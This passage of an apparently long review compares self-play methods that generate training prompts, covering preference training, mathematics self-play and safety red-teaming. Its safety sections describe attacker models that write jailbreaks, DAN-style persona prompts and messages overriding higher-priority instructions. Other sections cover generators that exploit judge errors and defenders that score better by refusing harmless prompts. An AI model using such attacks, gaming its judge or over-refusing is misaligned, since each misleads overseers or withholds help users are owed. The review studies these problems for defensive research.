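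Eva both selects prompts and rewrites them. Rewriting adds 4.8 points when eva samples prompts according to their gaps and 3.4 when it takes those with the widest gaps. But the runs without rewriting may have had less data, because they used only the "informative subset". If that was the quarter of prompts that eva usually selects, they trained on 2,500 prompts while eva trained on 10,000.

A second round of training on the original prompts, without selecting or rewriting any, would show how much of the gain comes from extra training. Ye and colleagues report that longer training on a fixed set did not match eva. They suspect the cause is a loss of plasticity, where a network becomes less able to learn as training continues.

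Training the initial Gemma model on the original and evolved prompts together, instead of in two rounds, gave a score of 59.8% on Arena-Hard, almost the same as eva's 60.1%. So once eva had written its prompts, they worked about as well in a fixed set as in a separate second round.

### Eva against more human prompts

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison between eva and human prompts with three other offline algorithms: SPPO, SimPO and ORPO. The last two need no reference model. With each algorithm, the second round used 10,000 prompts, either new human prompts from UltraFeedback or prompts from eva. The first three result columns show Arena-Hard win rates in percent, and the last two show eva's lead over human prompts in percentage points.

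| Algorithm | First round only | New human prompts | Eva | Lead on Arena-Hard | Lead on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 59.8 | 60.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 57.7 | 58.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 54.6 | 60.7 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 57.2 | 60.3 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Eva leads by an average of 2.7 points on Arena-Hard and 0.4 on AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench it leads by 0.14 to 0.26 points, mostly because of better answers in the second turn of each conversation. Ye and colleagues suggest that evolved prompts share features with follow-up questions.

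The SimPO comparison accounts for more than half of eva's total lead on Arena-Hard, but its control may have been unusually weak, since new human prompts raised the score by only 2.3 points. When Huang, Wu and colleagues reimplemented eva, 10,000 extra UltraFeedback prompts raised the same Gemma model's score by 8.3 points with SimPO, and eva's lead was 2.4 points.

These results suggest that rewriting old human prompts works at least as well as collecting new ones, which is useful to a developer who has run out. But they don't show that the rewriting has to adapt, because Ye and colleagues tested random rewriting only with DPO. Some of Eva's gains may also come from using a much larger model as the rewriter.

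The online experiments compare eva with training on a larger set of human prompts. RLOO scored 52.6% on Arena-Hard with 10,000 human prompts and 62.7% with 60,000. Eva, which started from 10,000 human prompts and trained on 30,000 prompts in total, scored 62.4%. It reached 63.0% in a run with more rewrites of each selected prompt. The 60,000 human prompts had a clearer advantage on length-controlled AlpacaEval, with 62.9% against eva's 61.0%.

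Eva therefore nearly matched the full human set with half as much training data and a sixth of the human prompts. A direct comparison would also need RLOO's score with 30,000 human prompts, which is missing. If that score rose by the same amount with each doubling of the data, it would reach about 58.8%, and eva would lead by 3.6 points. If it rose linearly with the amount of data, eva would lead by about 5.8 points. If 30,000 prompts were already enough to reach 62.7%, eva would have no lead.

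### Self-RedTeam against training the defender alone

In safety training, the natural control is a defender trained without a learning attacker. Liu and colleagues trained each of their five models both this way and with self-play. The figures below are percentages from runs that include the supervised training on harmless prompts. Lower is better for attacks. "Harmless" is the share of suspicious-looking harmless prompts that the model answers.

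| Model | WildJailbreak attacks: original | Defender only | Self-play | DAN attacks: defender only | Self-play | Harmless: defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6 | 65.5 | 53.9 | 32.8 | 33.0 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 21.4 | 22.2 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 25.9 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
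| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 99.1 | 43.2 | 24.0 | 45.2 | 39.6 | 89.4 | 80.6 |

On WildJailbreak, training the defender alone achieves 64% to 90% of the reduction in attack success that self-play achieves. Self-play lowers attack success by a further 4.5 to 19.2 points. On DAN, self-play improves on defender-only training only for the abliterated model. On HarmBench's adversarial prompts, it does better for three models and slightly worse for two.

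The self-play models also answer fewer harmless prompts in all five cases, so some of their advantage may come from refusing more often. This matters most for the abliterated Llama, which has both the largest safety gain and the largest drop in harmless prompts answered. Its 24.0% is an average over eight checkpoints, with a spread of plus or minus 8.1 points. If the ordinary Llama's results vary as much, its 4.5-point improvement could be noise.

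Self-play beats the control by more without the supervised training, by 16 to 28 points on WildJailbreak and, for the three Qwen models, by 6 to 8 points on DAN. Adding the supervised examples raised the success rate of DAN attacks on the 14-billion-parameter model from 4.0% to 10.6% after self-play, but lowered it from 12.2% to 10.4% in the control. So the examples seem to undo much of what the defender learned from the attacker, though most of the models need them to hold a good conversation.

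The control is also easier to beat than its description suggests. Its prompts appear to be plain seeds that no attacker has rewritten, although Liu and colleagues call them static attacks. The defender soon gave almost perfectly harmless responses to them. In self-play, an attacker disguises half of the seeds, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of training on disguised requests from any benefit of an attacker that adapts. The ready-made adversarial prompts in the WildJailbreak dataset would have made a better fixed control.

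This may also explain why the gains are concentrated on WildJailbreak. The seeds come from that dataset, and its test attacks disguise similar requests. Many DAN prompts instead tell the model to adopt a persona with no restrictions, which is probably further from what the attacker writes.

Self-play without the supervised stage uses 50% more training samples than the control and takes 44% to 48% longer. The extra samples are probably the attacker's own outputs, since it rewrites one seed for every two prompts the defender answers. If so, the defender answered no more prompts during training in self-play than in the control.

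### Attackers that do not learn

AdvGame provides a cleaner test. Paulus and colleagues trained one defender against an attacker that learned only to produce the right output format, not to write more successful attacks. This attacker still rewrote every seed, so the defender practiced on fresh, disguised requests. The results are percentages for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| Training | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Arena-Hard |
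|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Learning attacker | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |

Training with the fixed attacker achieves 99% of the reduction on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Most of AdvGame's safety gain therefore comes from training on rewritten requests with a good judge, whether or not the attacker improves. The difference on HarmBench is negligible, amounting to six attacks if the test used the same 1,500 as Self-RedTeam's.

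Freezing the attacker nearly doubles the share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeed, from 8.5% to 16.6%. This remaining difference matters more than the 87% figure suggests, because someone who can try repeatedly can exploit the weaknesses that training leaves.

In a small-scale experiment by Wallace and colleagues, each task put an instruction in a high-priority message, and the attacker wrote a lower-priority message to make the defender break that instruction. The learning attacker started as an internal OpenAI model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and the defender started as a smaller GPT-5-series model. Training against the learning attacker made the defender more robust than training against frozen attackers, whether or not those attackers could test drafts.

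The training record suggests why. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Simple attempts to override earlier instructions appeared early, while more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, appeared only later. A frozen attacker might write such an attack so rarely that the defender never trains on one. The theoretical argument that prompt frequency doesn't matter requires every prompt to appear, so a learning attacker's clearest advantage over a frozen one is in producing prompts that would otherwise be missing from training.

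Two details weaken the result. The held-out score seems to average the same direct-attack tests that OpenAI later used for GPT-5.6. GPT-Red generated the attacks in five of those six tests, which would give an advantage to a defender trained against a similar attacker. Wallace and colleagues also don't say whether the runs used equal computing power, and training an attacker takes much more of it than prompting a frozen one.

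### Frozen generators in reasoning and instruction following

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) used Absolute Zero's training code to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model with and without updates to the generator's role, while the responder kept learning. The entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of how varied they are, fell in both runs but stayed higher without generator updates. They think this is probably because ordinary self-play updates the same weights for both roles, which narrows the outputs faster.

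This may be a drawback of training the generator, but the comparison doesn't cover accuracy. Chae and colleagues still call the generator the critical component for improvement, because its questions became harder over training and the responder wrote longer answers to them. But this doesn't show that the responder needed the generator to change. When they changed the generator's reward to favor questions the responder solves half the time, validation accuracy fell by 2%.

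How much a trained generator adds varies across the studies that report accuracy. In *CompassPlay*'s tests, it added little to Absolute Zero's recipe. But a trained generator accounted for more than half of SEIF's gain in following constraints, and without one, Bailey and colleagues' theorem prover soon ran out of useful problems to train on.

Saturation could explain part of the disagreement. A trained generator should help most when the responder quickly masters everything a frozen generator writes, as happened in theorem proving. Responders rarely master chat prompts so completely when a reward model is the judge, which may be why random rewriting does fairly well there. This is a guess, because none of these studies varied how quickly the responder mastered its prompts.

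### What each comparison holds equal

| Comparison | Control | Held equal | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva with DPO | rewrites of prompts chosen at random | starting model, judge, rewriting method, number of prompts | none obvious, but only one seed |
| Eva with four offline algorithms | new human prompts | starting model, judge, number of prompts | who wrote the prompts |
| Eva with RLOO | 60,000 human prompts | starting model, judge | the control has twice as many training prompts |
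| Self-RedTeam | plain seeds, defender role only | starting model, judge, batch settings | disguised requests, training in the attacker role, 50% more samples |
| AdvGame | attacker that learns only the format | starting models, seeds, judge, defender's training method | none obvious |
| GPT-Red's small-scale test | frozen attackers, with and without test drafts | tasks, held-out tests | cost of training the attacker, tests that resemble its attacks |

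The comparisons of eva with random rewriting and of AdvGame with a fixed attacker come closest to isolating adaptation, but they test different kinds of it. Eva's rewriter never learns, so the random-rewriting control removes only the choice of which prompts to rewrite, while fixing AdvGame's attacker removes its learning.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive test would use one starting model, one judge and one model to write the prompts. Every responder would train on the same number of prompts, with the same number of responses and updates. Only the source of the prompts would differ:

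1. new human prompts;
2. rewrites of prompts chosen at random, all written before training;
3. rewrites that adapt to the responder during training;
4. the adaptive prompts from another responder's run, replayed in random order.

Comparing the human prompts with the random rewrites would measure the value of generated prompts, and comparing the random rewrites with the adaptive ones would measure the value of adapting. Replaying prompts, which psychologists would call a yoked control, would test whether a prompt has to suit the responder's current state or is good for any similar model. Ye and colleagues came close to this control when they mixed eva's prompts with the originals and trained from the start, as did OpenAI when it trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had learned to write against earlier models.

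The test would have to be much larger than existing ones. Detecting a 2.6-point difference four times out of five would take about 5,600 independent questions for each model, or half as many if the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5. It would also take repeated training runs. If the scores of identical runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, each condition would need about ten, even with unlimited test questions. Researchers should report results both for equal numbers of updates and for equal total computation, including the generator's.

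For safety, the second condition would use a frozen attacker with as many chances to test its drafts as the learning attacker gets. After training, researchers should train a new attacker from scratch against each defender, because a fixed set of test attacks favors whichever defender trained on similar ones. They should also measure how many harmless prompts each defender refuses, so that a defender can't score better simply by refusing more prompts.

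If the replayed prompts worked as well as live ones, one developer could run the generator once and publish its prompts as a fixed list for others to train similar models on. If they worked clearly worse, each new model would need a generator running alongside it.

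## How generated prompts lose variety, and what preserves it

A prompt generator that adapts to the responder can still write nearly the same prompt repeatedly. Researchers have measured this in generators that write attacks for safety training and in generators that write mathematics problems. It happens mostly because of how the generator is rewarded.

### Why a reward for difficulty narrows the prompts

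Suppose the responder stays frozen and each prompt $x$ earns the generator a fixed reward $R(x)$. The generator's expected reward is

$$\sum_x \pi_\phi(x)\,R(x),$$

which is a weighted average. No average exceeds its largest member, so the generator does best by putting all its probability on the single prompt with the highest reward. Writing a second prompt that earns almost as much would only lower the average.

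A KL penalty softens this. The ideal generator then has the same form as the ideal responder in ordinary preference training, so for two prompts $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi_\phi(a)}{\pi_\phi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\Big).$$

If the starting model writes $a$ and $b$ equally often, $a$ earns 0.3 more than $b$, and $\beta$ is 0.05, then $a$ becomes about 400 times as common as $b$. If two kinds of prompt earn equal rewards, their starting ratio doesn't change, so a kind that the starting model writes a hundredth as often as the other stays a hundredth as common, however useful it is. This fits a warning in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on training task generators, that KL penalties can drive collapse.

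If the responder trains too, the generator has to move on from prompts the responder has mastered. This produces variety over time, but at any moment the generator may still be writing only one kind of prompt. If the responder then forgets what it learned, the generator can return to its old prompts, and the cycle repeats.

A generator keeps its prompts varied only if the reward for a prompt falls as similar prompts become more common. A mixture of prompts can then earn a higher expected reward than any single prompt, which is impossible when each prompt's reward is fixed. GPO's diversity term and most later remedies work this way. They differ in how they define similarity and how far back the comparison with earlier prompts goes.

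Concern about repetitive tasks predates language-model self-play. In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' scheme, Alice sets tasks for Bob and learns how hard the current one was for him, but she has no record of earlier tasks. *Memory Augmented Self-Play* (2018) pointed out that she may therefore waste episodes by setting similar tasks, and gave her a memory of past episodes to address this.

### Attackers that settle on one tactic

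Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam's attacker, which trains alongside its defender, with one trained against a frozen defender. GPT-4o sorted both sets of attacks into 35 known jailbreak tactics. The attacker with the frozen defender used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% for Self-RedTeam's attacker. The effective number of tactics, a count that gives little weight to rare ones, was 1.9 with the frozen defender and 4.6 with co-training, which is still far below 35.

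Co-trained attacks were also 17.8% more diverse when measured by sentence-embedding similarity. The base model's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to the model, was 24.7 on these attacks and 8.6 on the others. Liu and colleagues interpret the higher perplexity as novelty, although awkward wording would also raise it.

The attacker's prompts narrowed even though it started from many different seed prompts. Against the frozen defender, it kept turning unrelated seeds into requests about a "disinformation campaign", and its rewrites became less faithful to the seeds. Varied seeds therefore preserve variety only if something makes the generator stick to them. Self-RedTeam's faithfulness bonus does this weakly, because it compares only the labels "harmful" and "benign". An attacker could turn a request for malware into one for disinformation and still get the bonus.

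Co-training doesn't always prevent collapse. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning that precedes each attack, self-play produced the least varied attacks of any setup, including the one with a frozen defender. Wallace and colleagues also saw attacks narrow in self-play, which led them to train GPT-Red against many defenders. Attackers trained without a learning defender were more prone to this narrowing and did worse against defenders not used in their training.

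The argument about averages explains why GPT-Red's defenders need to differ in which attacks they resist. An attacker that can probe its opponent may have a different best attack for each defender, but if one attack beats them all, the attacker can again do best by using it every time. GPT-Red seems to tailor its attacks, but Wallace and colleagues give no figures comparing the diversity of attacks with one defender and with many. They judged the attacks to be varied by reading them.

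### How repetition gets past a word-matching penalty

In mathematics, most of the evidence concerns *R-Zero* (2025), the self-play method that many later systems use as a baseline. Like J-Zero, it groups similarly worded questions into clusters and gives each question a repetition penalty equal to its cluster's share of the batch. R-Zero compares wording with BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts the short runs of words, or n-grams, that two texts share.

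A word-matching test misses paraphrases. Take these two requests:

- "Write a toast for my sister's wedding."
- "My sibling is getting married and I need something to say at dinner."

The same answer can serve two prompts that don't share even two consecutive words, but an n-gram test treats them as unrelated. Such repetition can be even harder to spot in mathematics. For example, working out how many chickens and rabbits there are from the number of heads and legs is the same problem as working out how many cars and motorcycles there are from the number of vehicles and wheels.

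Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, measured how much repetition remained in R-Zero's training data. They took 200 questions from the fifth round and had GPT-5.6 Sol group them by underlying task. The three largest groups made up 59.5% of the sample, yet R-Zero's own clustering method split the largest group into 22 clusters.

This splitting nearly removes the penalty. Suppose 44 of 200 questions are of one type. Each question would lose 0.22 of reward if they were all in a single cluster, but only 0.01 if they were split into 22 clusters of two, so the generator can keep writing them with almost no penalty. Between the first and fifth rounds, the share of questions in the five largest groups rose from 17% to 69%.

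The penalty also covers only the current batch. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero's penalty fell during training while its questions became more similar to each other and to those from earlier rounds. The share of questions that GPT-4o classified as duplicates of earlier ones rose from 71% to 84%.

As an example of paraphrases that BLEU misses, Li, He and colleagues give three versions of a question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" so that no two vowels are adjacent. One begins "Find the number of ways" and the other two "How many ways", but the rest of the wording is nearly identical. By the usual formula, each pair scores roughly 0.5 to 0.7 out of 1, which is high for BLEU, so a word-matching penalty might well have caught them if they had been in the same batch. They came from different rounds, which R-Zero never compares, so they illustrate R-Zero's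 lack of memory better than the weakness of BLEU.

### R-Diverse: a memory bank and a measure of skill

R-Diverse, which Li, He and colleagues posted in February 2026, keeps R-Zero's reward for difficulty and changes how it measures repetition. It stores an embedding $e$ of each suitable past question in a memory bank $\mathcal{M}$. A new question with embedding $\phi(q)$ then pays the penalty

$$P(q) = \tfrac12\Big[\max_{e\in\mathcal{M}}\cos(\phi(q),e) - 0.5\Big]_+ + \tfrac12\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{e\in\mathcal{M}}\cos(\phi(q),e) - 0.25\Big]_+,$$

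where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a question has a similarity of 0.9 to its nearest predecessor and 0.35 to the bank on average. Its penalty is $0.5\times0.4 + 0.5\times0.1 = 0.25$. Since the reward for difficulty can't exceed 0.5, the question loses at least half of what it would have earned.

The first term catches close copies of a single old question, and the second discourages questions in areas the generator has already covered heavily. An average alone would miss copies. For example, Jana and colleagues monitor GASP with buffer dissimilarity, which is one minus a new task's average similarity to all earlier tasks. An exact copy of one of 1,000 unrelated tasks lowers this measure by only 0.001.

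R-Diverse also compares questions by how one would solve them. A 7-billion-parameter coding model translates each question into a short Python function, moving the numbers into the function's arguments and replacing names such as "apples" with $x$ and $y$. A second model turns the function into an embedding. A problem about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and motorcycles then get similar embeddings, because both become the same pair of equations. The function doesn't have to solve the problem correctly, as long as it keeps the problem's structure.

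Finally, 30% of the responder's training questions come from earlier rounds. This reduces forgetting, which would otherwise make old questions hard again and encourage the generator to repeat them.

The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Responder | Before training | R-Zero, best round | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
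| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

On the smaller model, removing the memory, which also took the old questions out of the responder's training, lowered the final score to 49.6%. Going back to R-Zero's word matching lowered it to 50.5%. Removing only the old questions from the responder's training lowered it by 1.4 points, so part of the memory's benefit comes from the responder reviewing old questions, separately from any effect on what the generator writes.

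Li, He and colleagues report that R-Diverse improved in every round, but this result depends on one noisy test, the 2025 AIME, where the smaller model's score varied between 2.2% and 16.0% from round to round. The average of the other six benchmarks fell slightly, from 58.1% in the third round to 57.6% in the fourth. The evidence that R-Diverse avoids R-Zero's decline over five rounds is stronger than the evidence that it improves steadily.

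The share of questions that GPT-4o labeled as duplicates fell from 59% to 53% under R-Diverse. That is still more than half, but the standard was strict. GPT-4o was instructed to count two problems as duplicates if they used the same core technique, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt.

### Counting visits to each kind of problem

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, keeps a running count of topics instead of a bank of questions. The method, Prism, first sorts about 12,500 problems from the MATH training set into 128 clusters by the similarity of their embeddings. During self-play it assigns each new question to the nearest cluster and counts the visits, with older visits gradually fading. With $n_c$ as the count for the question's cluster and $\bar n$ as the average count, the generator's reward is

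$$r(q) = g(q)\,\big(1 + 5\,e^{-n_c/\bar n}\big),$$

where $g(q)$ measures whether the question has suitable difficulty. A question from a cluster the generator has never visited earns six times $g(q)$. With an average number of visits the multiplier is 2.8, and with three times the average it is only 1.2. Because the bonus multiplies $g(q)$, a question that is too hard or too easy earns nothing, however rare its topic.

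These are the coverage statistics for questions from the untrained model, R-Zero and Prism:

| Generator | Clusters in use, out of 128 | Share of questions in the ten largest clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 42.4% |

R-Zero's training therefore left it with a narrower range of topics than it started with. One cluster held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average, and almost all asked for the smallest $n$ that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

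Prism measures its success with the same clusters that it rewards the generator for visiting, as Mishra acknowledges. The generator could cover the clusters evenly while repeating one question within each. The clusters also can't represent kinds of problem that are missing from MATH.

It is less clear that the wider coverage produced a better responder. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, Prism scored 81.0% and R-Zero 79.6%. Prism also starts each round's generator from the latest responder, and with the coverage bonus alone it scored 80.5%. Scores near 80% on this test have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so either difference from R-Zero could be noise. Changing the bonus factor from 5 to 1 gave 78.3%, and changing it to 8 gave 78.8%, both below R-Zero. Mishra takes this as a sign that too strong a bonus makes the generator favor obscure topics, which is plausible, but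 these differences are also small for a test of this size.

### Asking whether two questions are the same

R-Quest, the system in *Questioning the Questions* from October 2026, uses a frozen copy of the starting model to detect repetition. The copy compares each new question with eight others drawn at random from the same batch. If it judges any of them to be the same type of task, the new question gets no reward. A question whose type makes up a share $p$ of the batch passes with probability of about $(1-p)^8$, which is 43% for a type that fills a tenth of the batch and 6% for one that fills three tenths. The expected reward for a question therefore falls as the generator produces more of its type.

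In the fifth round, the five largest types made up 24% of R-Quest's questions, compared with 69% of R-Zero's. GPT-5.6 Sol grouped the questions into types, so the measure doesn't simply repeat the judgments R-Quest used in training.

Too much variety can also hurt the responder. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight cut the five largest question types' share of the fourth round from 30.0% to 16.8%, but the responder did worse at mathematics in every round. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that the stricter check also removes harder versions of familiar problems, which a learner may need.

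*OCNR* (one-class novelty rewards), presented at ICML in 2026, instead trains a detector on the responder's internal representations of problems it has already studied. The detector learns only from these problems, which are the "one class" in the name. The generator receives a penalty for questions that the detector classifies as familiar. Novelty is therefore relative to the responder, so two questions that look different to a reader could still count as the same.

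Li, Huang and colleagues compared all of these methods except Prism. The figures are average percent accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, from the best of five rounds.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.2 | 24.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| OCNR | 49.6 | 28.1 |
| R-Diverse | 49.8 | 28.6 |
| R-Quest | 51.6 | 30.7 |

R-Diverse leads R-Zero's best round on the Qwen model by 0.7 points here, compared with 3.5 in its own paper. OCNR has almost no lead, but it is mainly meant to prevent the later decline, which a comparison of best rounds can't show.

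R-Quest's advantage comes only partly from variety, because it also trains the responder to reject invalid questions. On the Qwen model, it scored 51.0% without the novelty check and 50.3% without the validity check. Over ten rounds, the version with only the novelty check eventually collapsed, while the version with only the validity check declined slightly but stayed above the starting model. Varied questions alone therefore don't sustain self-play, and R-Diverse's five rounds may have been too few to show the same problem.

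### Entropy as a warning sign

The entropy of a model's output takes little compute to track during training. Chae and colleagues saw it fall during Absolute Zero's training and also measured it separately for the two roles. The generator's entropy stayed above the responder's in both the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models. Changing the generator's reward to favor questions the responder solves half the time had little effect on entropy. Chae and colleagues suggest rewarding entropy directly or encouraging more varied questions, but didn't test either.

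A generator with very low entropy must be repeating itself, but high entropy doesn't guarantee useful variety. A generator that wrote the same addition problem with random digits would have fairly high entropy and still exercise only one skill. Entropy is more informative alongside another measure, such as the share of duplicates. In R-Diverse, the generator's entropy rose from 0.64 to 0.94 while the share of duplicates fell.

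### What each remedy catches and misses

| Remedy | Catches | Misses | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram penalty within a batch (R-Zero) | near-copies in the same batch | paraphrases, and anything from earlier rounds | mathematics |
| Cluster counts (Prism) | overused topics, across rounds | repeats within a rare topic | mathematics |
| Memory bank with solution programs (R-Diverse) | old questions, and the same method in a new story | tasks that no program can express | mathematics |
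| Detector of familiar problems (OCNR) | questions close to what the responder has studied | differences the responder doesn't represent | mathematics and code |
| Pairwise judgments (R-Quest) | the same task in new words | repeats from earlier rounds, and rare types within a batch | mathematics |
| Several defenders (GPT-Red) | reliance on one defender's weakness | an attack that beats every defender | safety |
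| Seed prompts (Self-RedTeam) | repeated subjects, if rewrites stay close to the seeds | one tactic applied to every seed | safety |

GPO combines word matching with a penalty on ordinary sentence embeddings. In the similarities it can detect, the embedding penalty falls between an n-gram test and a solution program. It should treat the two requests for a wedding toast as similar, but it may miss the link between the rabbit and motorcycle prompts because their subjects differ. It may also wrongly penalize requests for a wedding toast and a wedding budget because they share a subject.

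Absolute Zero uses memory without any penalty. For two of its three kinds of coding puzzle, the system gives the generator a few randomly chosen past puzzles and instructs it to write something different. This takes little compute, but the generator receives only a small sample of what it has written, and its reward doesn't penalize it for ignoring the instruction.

### Variety in preference training

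Most of the detailed measurements come from mathematics and code. The safety results are closer to preference training because a learned judge scores the responses, but they describe jailbreak tactics, not ordinary requests. The evidence for general chat is mostly indirect, such as the drift of eva's prompts toward mathematics and code.

R-Diverse's measure of skill is the hardest remedy to adapt to preference training, because it relies on solution programs and a request for a wedding toast has none. Li, He and colleagues say that their method may not work in areas that are hard to formalize. Comparing the grading criteria for two prompts could be a substitute, since prompts with the same criteria probably exercise similar skills. R-Quest's approach needs less adaptation, because a model can judge whether two requests call for essentially the same answer without knowing the best answer.

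Prism's counts would also work with clusters of real user requests, but pushing the generator to cover every cluster equally would be a mistake. People ask for help with emails far more often than with sonnets, so a responder with limited capacity should train more on emails. A better version would give a bonus only to clusters whose share of the generated prompts is smaller than their share of real requests.

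## How generated prompts become invalid or exploit the judge, and what prevents it

Varied prompts can still be bad training material. A prompt may have no good answer, a rewrite may ask for something different from the original, or the judge may prefer the wrong response. All three can increase the generator's reward, because it depends on the responder's scores regardless of what caused them.

| Problem | Example | Why it can pay the generator | What it can teach the responder |
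|---|---|---|---|
| No good answer | a question about which of two brothers is older that gives neither age | low or divided scores resemble those of a hard prompt | to guess instead of pointing out what is missing |
| Drift from the original task | a question about choosing a door lock becomes a request for help with a burglary | changing the task can be easier than disguising it | to refuse too often, if many harmless requests turn into harmful ones |
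| Judge error | a request for a short biography, where the judge prefers the version with an invented award | the mistake widens the gap between scores, or lowers the score of a good response | to repeat whatever the judge wrongly prefers |

A careful reader can often spot an unanswerable prompt from its text alone. Spotting drift also requires the original prompt, and spotting a judge's error requires the responses and their scores, so a single filter is unlikely to catch all three problems.

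### Why a difficulty filter lets invalid questions through

R-Zero rewards its generator most when half of the responder's answers to a mathematics question agree. Answers disagree when a question is hard, but also when it is missing a condition or contains a contradiction.

Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check 200 of R-Zero's questions from each round. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero keeps only questions on which 30% to 80% of the answers agree. Of the fifth-round questions that passed this filter, only 27.6% were valid, so a valid question was about 60% as likely to pass as an invalid one.

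They also trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in one set and repaired by GPT-5.6 Sol in the other. After training, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 46.5% with the invalid questions and 49.9% with the repaired ones. The untrained model scored 46.2%, so training on the set with invalid questions raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Some of the difference between the two sets could come from other improvements that GPT-5.6 Sol made during the repairs.

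The R-Quest system teaches the responder to answer "INVALID" when a question is flawed. Before self-play begins, the responder trains on questions that GPT-5.6 Sol has labeled, with a penalty for rejecting valid ones. During self-play, it answers each new question nine times. If more than half of the answers are "INVALID", the responder doesn't train on that question, and the generator's reward is $\tfrac12-u$, where $u$ is the share of "INVALID" answers. For example, seven "INVALID" answers out of nine give a reward of −0.28.

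After ten rounds, R-Quest's responder scored 5.8 points above the starting model and R-Zero's scored 11.6 points below it, though R-Quest's check for repetition also contributed. R-Quest's generator trains against the responder's verdicts, so it could still learn to write flawed questions that the responder doesn't recognize as flawed. R-Quest partly guards against this by mixing some of the labeled questions into every round.

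### Filtering the tasks or grounding the reward

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filtering the tasks or improving the reward matters more. In the paper's terms, a data gate decides which generated tasks enter the training set, and the reward determines what the model learns from them. A reward is grounded if it depends on a correct answer from outside the model.

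One 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model plays both roles. As generator, it writes a short Python program and an input. As responder, it predicts what the program will print. Pu and colleagues varied three things:

- **The gate.** When it is on, the system runs each program twice and admits the task only if the program works and prints the same output both times. When it is off, the system admits any task in a readable format.
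- **The responder's reward.** The grounded version pays for matching the program's real output. The other version pays each answer according to the share of the 16 sampled answers that agree with it.
- **The generator's reward.** This is one minus the responder's success rate. The grounded version measures success against the real output, and the ungrounded version uses the output that the generator itself claimed.

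They repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, where every accepted expression gives exactly one whole number. This rules out ambiguous outputs and any advantage from having seen Python before. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Gate | Generator's reward | Responder's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14 | 53 |
| On | grounded | grounded | 71 | 61 |
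| On | grounded | agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | ungrounded | agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | grounded | grounded | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | ungrounded | grounded | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | grounded | agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | ungrounded | agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

The model learned Python under every combination tested with the gate on, even when neither reward used the real output. Its Python accuracy always fell to almost zero when the gate was off.

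The agreement reward failed because the responder learned to give the same answer every time. Sixteen identical wrong answers all earn full reward, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. Within about 200 steps, agreement was almost perfect but accuracy was almost zero. Pu and colleagues found that bad tasks came to earn more reward than clean ones, so one cannot rely on low rewards to limit the harm they do.

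The grounded reward failed in Python for a different reason. The generator wrote programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, so the responder could not predict the "correct" answer.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. The Python results support this, but their filter runs the code, so it draws on facts from outside the model. The experiment shows that such facts can enter through the filter instead of the reward. It doesn't show that any filter would work, and R-Zero's filter, which relies only on agreement, made its training data worse.

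Results in the tiny language also weaken the claim that no reward is enough without a gate. The grounded responder reward prevented collapse there, and one of the two runs reached 58%, close to the gated runs' 60% to 63%. With 150 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 4 points. Pu and colleagues explain that the language acts as a gate because it can't produce ambiguous outputs.

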